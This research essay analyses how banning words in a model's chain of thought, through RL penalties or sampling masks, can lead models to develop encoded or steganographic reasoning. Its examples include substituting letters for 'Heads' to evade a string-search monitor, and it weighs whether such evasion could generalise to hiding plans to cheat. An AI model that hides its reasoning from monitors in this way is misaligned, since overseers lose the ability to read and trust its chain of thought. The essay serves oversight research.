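Skaf and colleagues had to help the coin model find its letter code. Even after extensive tuning, only one of three six-hour training runs in the final setup reached the maximum reward. They sampled at a temperature of 1.1, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and added a strong reward for keeping the choices spread out. They phased in the penalties so that the model could learn the task first, because codes seemed easier to find once it had. They also deducted 2 points for any response of 30 tokens or fewer, since the model could otherwise have easily avoided banned words by writing no reasoning at all.

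Two further tests suggest that the model had trouble discovering a code rather than using one. When the prompt told it to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, it learned faster and more reliably. Training also sped up when the researchers added ready-made, high-reward solutions to the batches, and the effect grew as they raised the share of these solutions to 10%. The researchers describe this as weak evidence that current models would have trouble discovering a strict code unprompted.

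The extra randomness and the phased penalties make codes more likely than in ordinary training. The models are also tiny by current standards, and it isn't obvious whether larger ones would be more or less likely to develop a code. A larger model has more ways to rephrase something, but it can also track a coin without writing anything down, so the words could disappear without a code replacing them. The penalty relied on a simple string search, and a reader or a second language model would soon have noticed the letters. That is an important limitation when judging whether models can deceive a capable monitor, but it hardly matters for word bans, because a mask also works from a list.

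Schulz and colleagues tested how much harder it is for models to learn steganographic reasoning, which is hidden inside text about something else, than encoded reasoning. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned encoded reasoning almost immediately, but its steganographic reasoning stalled at 69% accuracy after 760 steps, where chance is 50%. Fine-tuning on correct examples eventually taught steganographic reasoning to some models but not others. The exception was a task with many arbitrary choices, packing items into a knapsack in several different ways, where Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 100% within about 20 steps of reinforcement learning. All these models were explicitly trained in the skill, and a word ban provides no such training, so the failures suggest that a ban is unlikely to produce steganographic reasoning by accident in most kinds of text.

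### Which findings should carry over to masks

Task reward favours keeping useful content under a mask, just as it does under a penalty. If a mask removed "Heads" and "Tails" from the reasoning, the coin model would still need to record which side is up, and rollouts that recorded it another way would still answer more questions correctly. This incentive produced the letters in the penalty experiment. The penalty only discouraged the usual words, whereas a mask blocks them completely.

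A mask may even make a code easier for the model to find. Reinforcement learning can make a behaviour more common only if the behaviour sometimes succeeds during training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a similar point, that exploration determines which behaviours the reward function evaluates. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives an example from a game in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works. Reinforcement learning taught language models to switch to another tool when the familiar one was a poor choice, and closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the untrained model and the best possible policy. But where successful switches were rare in training, it strengthened their preference for the familiar tool and left them worse off than with no training.

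Under a penalty, a model that strongly prefers "Heads" rarely tries anything else at the beginning. If it gives "Heads" a probability of 0.99 and "R" a probability of 0.001, it would write "R" once in a thousand attempts. With "Heads" masked, the other tokens share the remaining 0.01, so it would write "R" once in ten attempts. The mask forces the model to switch every time, much as the researchers did when they inserted ready-made solutions.

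Most of these forced switches would be readable, however. The remaining 1% of probability would go mainly to "heads", "Head" or "H", and the model would have no reason to move on to "R" unless the developer banned those too. Even then, "R" would work as a code only if the model used it for the same side throughout and interpreted it correctly at the end, and masking ensures neither. The failure of two out of three coin runs may therefore overstate how hard codes are to find under a mask with a very thorough ban list. Under a short list, the model should settle on a readable substitute before it needs a code.

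Models should also learn to move the content elsewhere under a mask, as they do under a penalty. If a developer masks "wait" only between the tags that mark the reasoning, the model can still recheck its work after the closing tag. The models that Yu and colleagues tested already did some of this without any training. If late checks raise the reward, reinforcement learning would make them more common. Formatting instructions in the prompt should matter under a mask, as under a penalty, because an instruction to write in lower case makes a lower-case substitute more likely from the first rollout.

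### Which findings should not carry over

The incentive to write less comes mostly from the penalty on banned strings, which a model can avoid by leaving its chain of thought empty. Skaf and colleagues therefore needed a minimum length and an offset to the KL penalty to keep their models reasoning in writing. A masked rollout contains no banned strings at any length, so shortening it brings no extra reward. Training could still favour shorter reasoning if the ban makes long reasoning less reliable, as in the earlier example of a shortcut that replaces a full calculation, or if the developer also rewards brevity.

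The penalty also taught the model to avoid the banned word, which a mask may not do. Every rollout containing "Heads" lost points, so the update directly lowered the word's probability, and the model then wrote "R" even though it could still have written "Heads". If the training code masks both sampling and the loss, the update doesn't directly lower the probability of "Heads", so the model might learn to use "R" while the mask is on and return to "Heads" as soon as the developer lifts it. This substitution would be hard to detect in tests without the mask, but it would also do little harm there, because the model would be using the ordinary words again.

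Blocking banned words is more like penalising them if the training code leaves the mask out of the loss, because imitation, or importance weighting without a baseline, then acts like a penalty the developer never specified. Predictions from the penalty experiments should fit these cases better, though no experiment has tested this.

It is harder to say whether avoidance would spread to words that aren't on the list. In the story task, the penalties reduced the model's use of names in general, presumably because the same weights make it write "James" in one story and "Abigail" in another. Training with a mask and a masked loss never lowers the probability of "James", so it doesn't train the model to avoid "Abigail" either. Imitation could still spread avoidance, because a student trained on thousands of stories in which the reasoning always uses initials instead of names could apply that pattern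 to names it has never seen.

The penalty also rewards a model for thinking about the penalty. If a model writes in its reasoning that it should avoid characters' names and then does so, the rollout scores higher than one that uses the names, and the update makes this kind of reasoning more common. Under a mask, a rollout that contains the same thought complies no better than any other. The thought could help only indirectly, by letting the model plan a sentence that doesn't need the blocked tokens, which is useful when the mask would otherwise force a bad continuation. The model that Tuccio and colleagues trained under a grammar did learn to avoid one such continuation, but it did so by learning to produce better translations, and it had nothing to gain from hiding anything.

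### Whether a workaround could spread to other tasks

Skaf and colleagues worry that a harmless ban could teach a model to hide things that matter. For example, a developer might penalise swearing in the chain of thought and end up with a model that also disguises plans to cheat. Their results show that avoidance spread from some names to others within one task, but leave open whether it would spread from one kind of task to another.

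Recent theory suggests when this could happen. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments over habits that work in only one. Working out what earns reward and doing that is a general strategy, while writing "times" for an asterisk helps only in multiplication problems.

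*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler mathematical model. A general strategy can win even if the model rarely uses it at first, provided the training is varied enough. When the strategy's starting probability and the diversity of the training are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line. Every tenfold drop in starting probability therefore requires about the same multiplicative increase in diversity.

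A local habit is reinforced only on its own task. With one task and one fixed list, as in the multiplication experiment, the model uses its substitute in every rollout, and nothing more general is needed. If a developer spreads the same number of rollouts over a thousand tasks with different banned words, each substitute gets little reinforcement, while a general method for getting around word lists would earn reward on every task. The story task falls between these cases because each story bans different names, and it was the task where avoidance generalised.

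Neither work tests word bans, so applying them here is an inference. It suggests that the two methods carry different risks. When penalties vary, the general strategy that would raise reward most is to identify what the scorer penalises and leave it out of the text. This would worry a developer who relies on reading the chain of thought, because the strategy would work as well for a plan to cheat as for a swear word. When masks vary, the scorer never penalises a banned word, so the model gets no reward for complying in this way. The more useful general skill is rephrasing fluently when the usual word is unavailable, and capable models have most of that skill before training starts.

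The difference would shrink if the developer combined a mask with a penalty, as Saunders and colleagues did with the Road Runner agent that got past their filter. The same would apply to a language model if its sampler blocked a list of words and a second model deducted points for anything resembling them. The mask would make the language model use substitutes from the first rollout, and the penalty would favour those that the second model did not detect.
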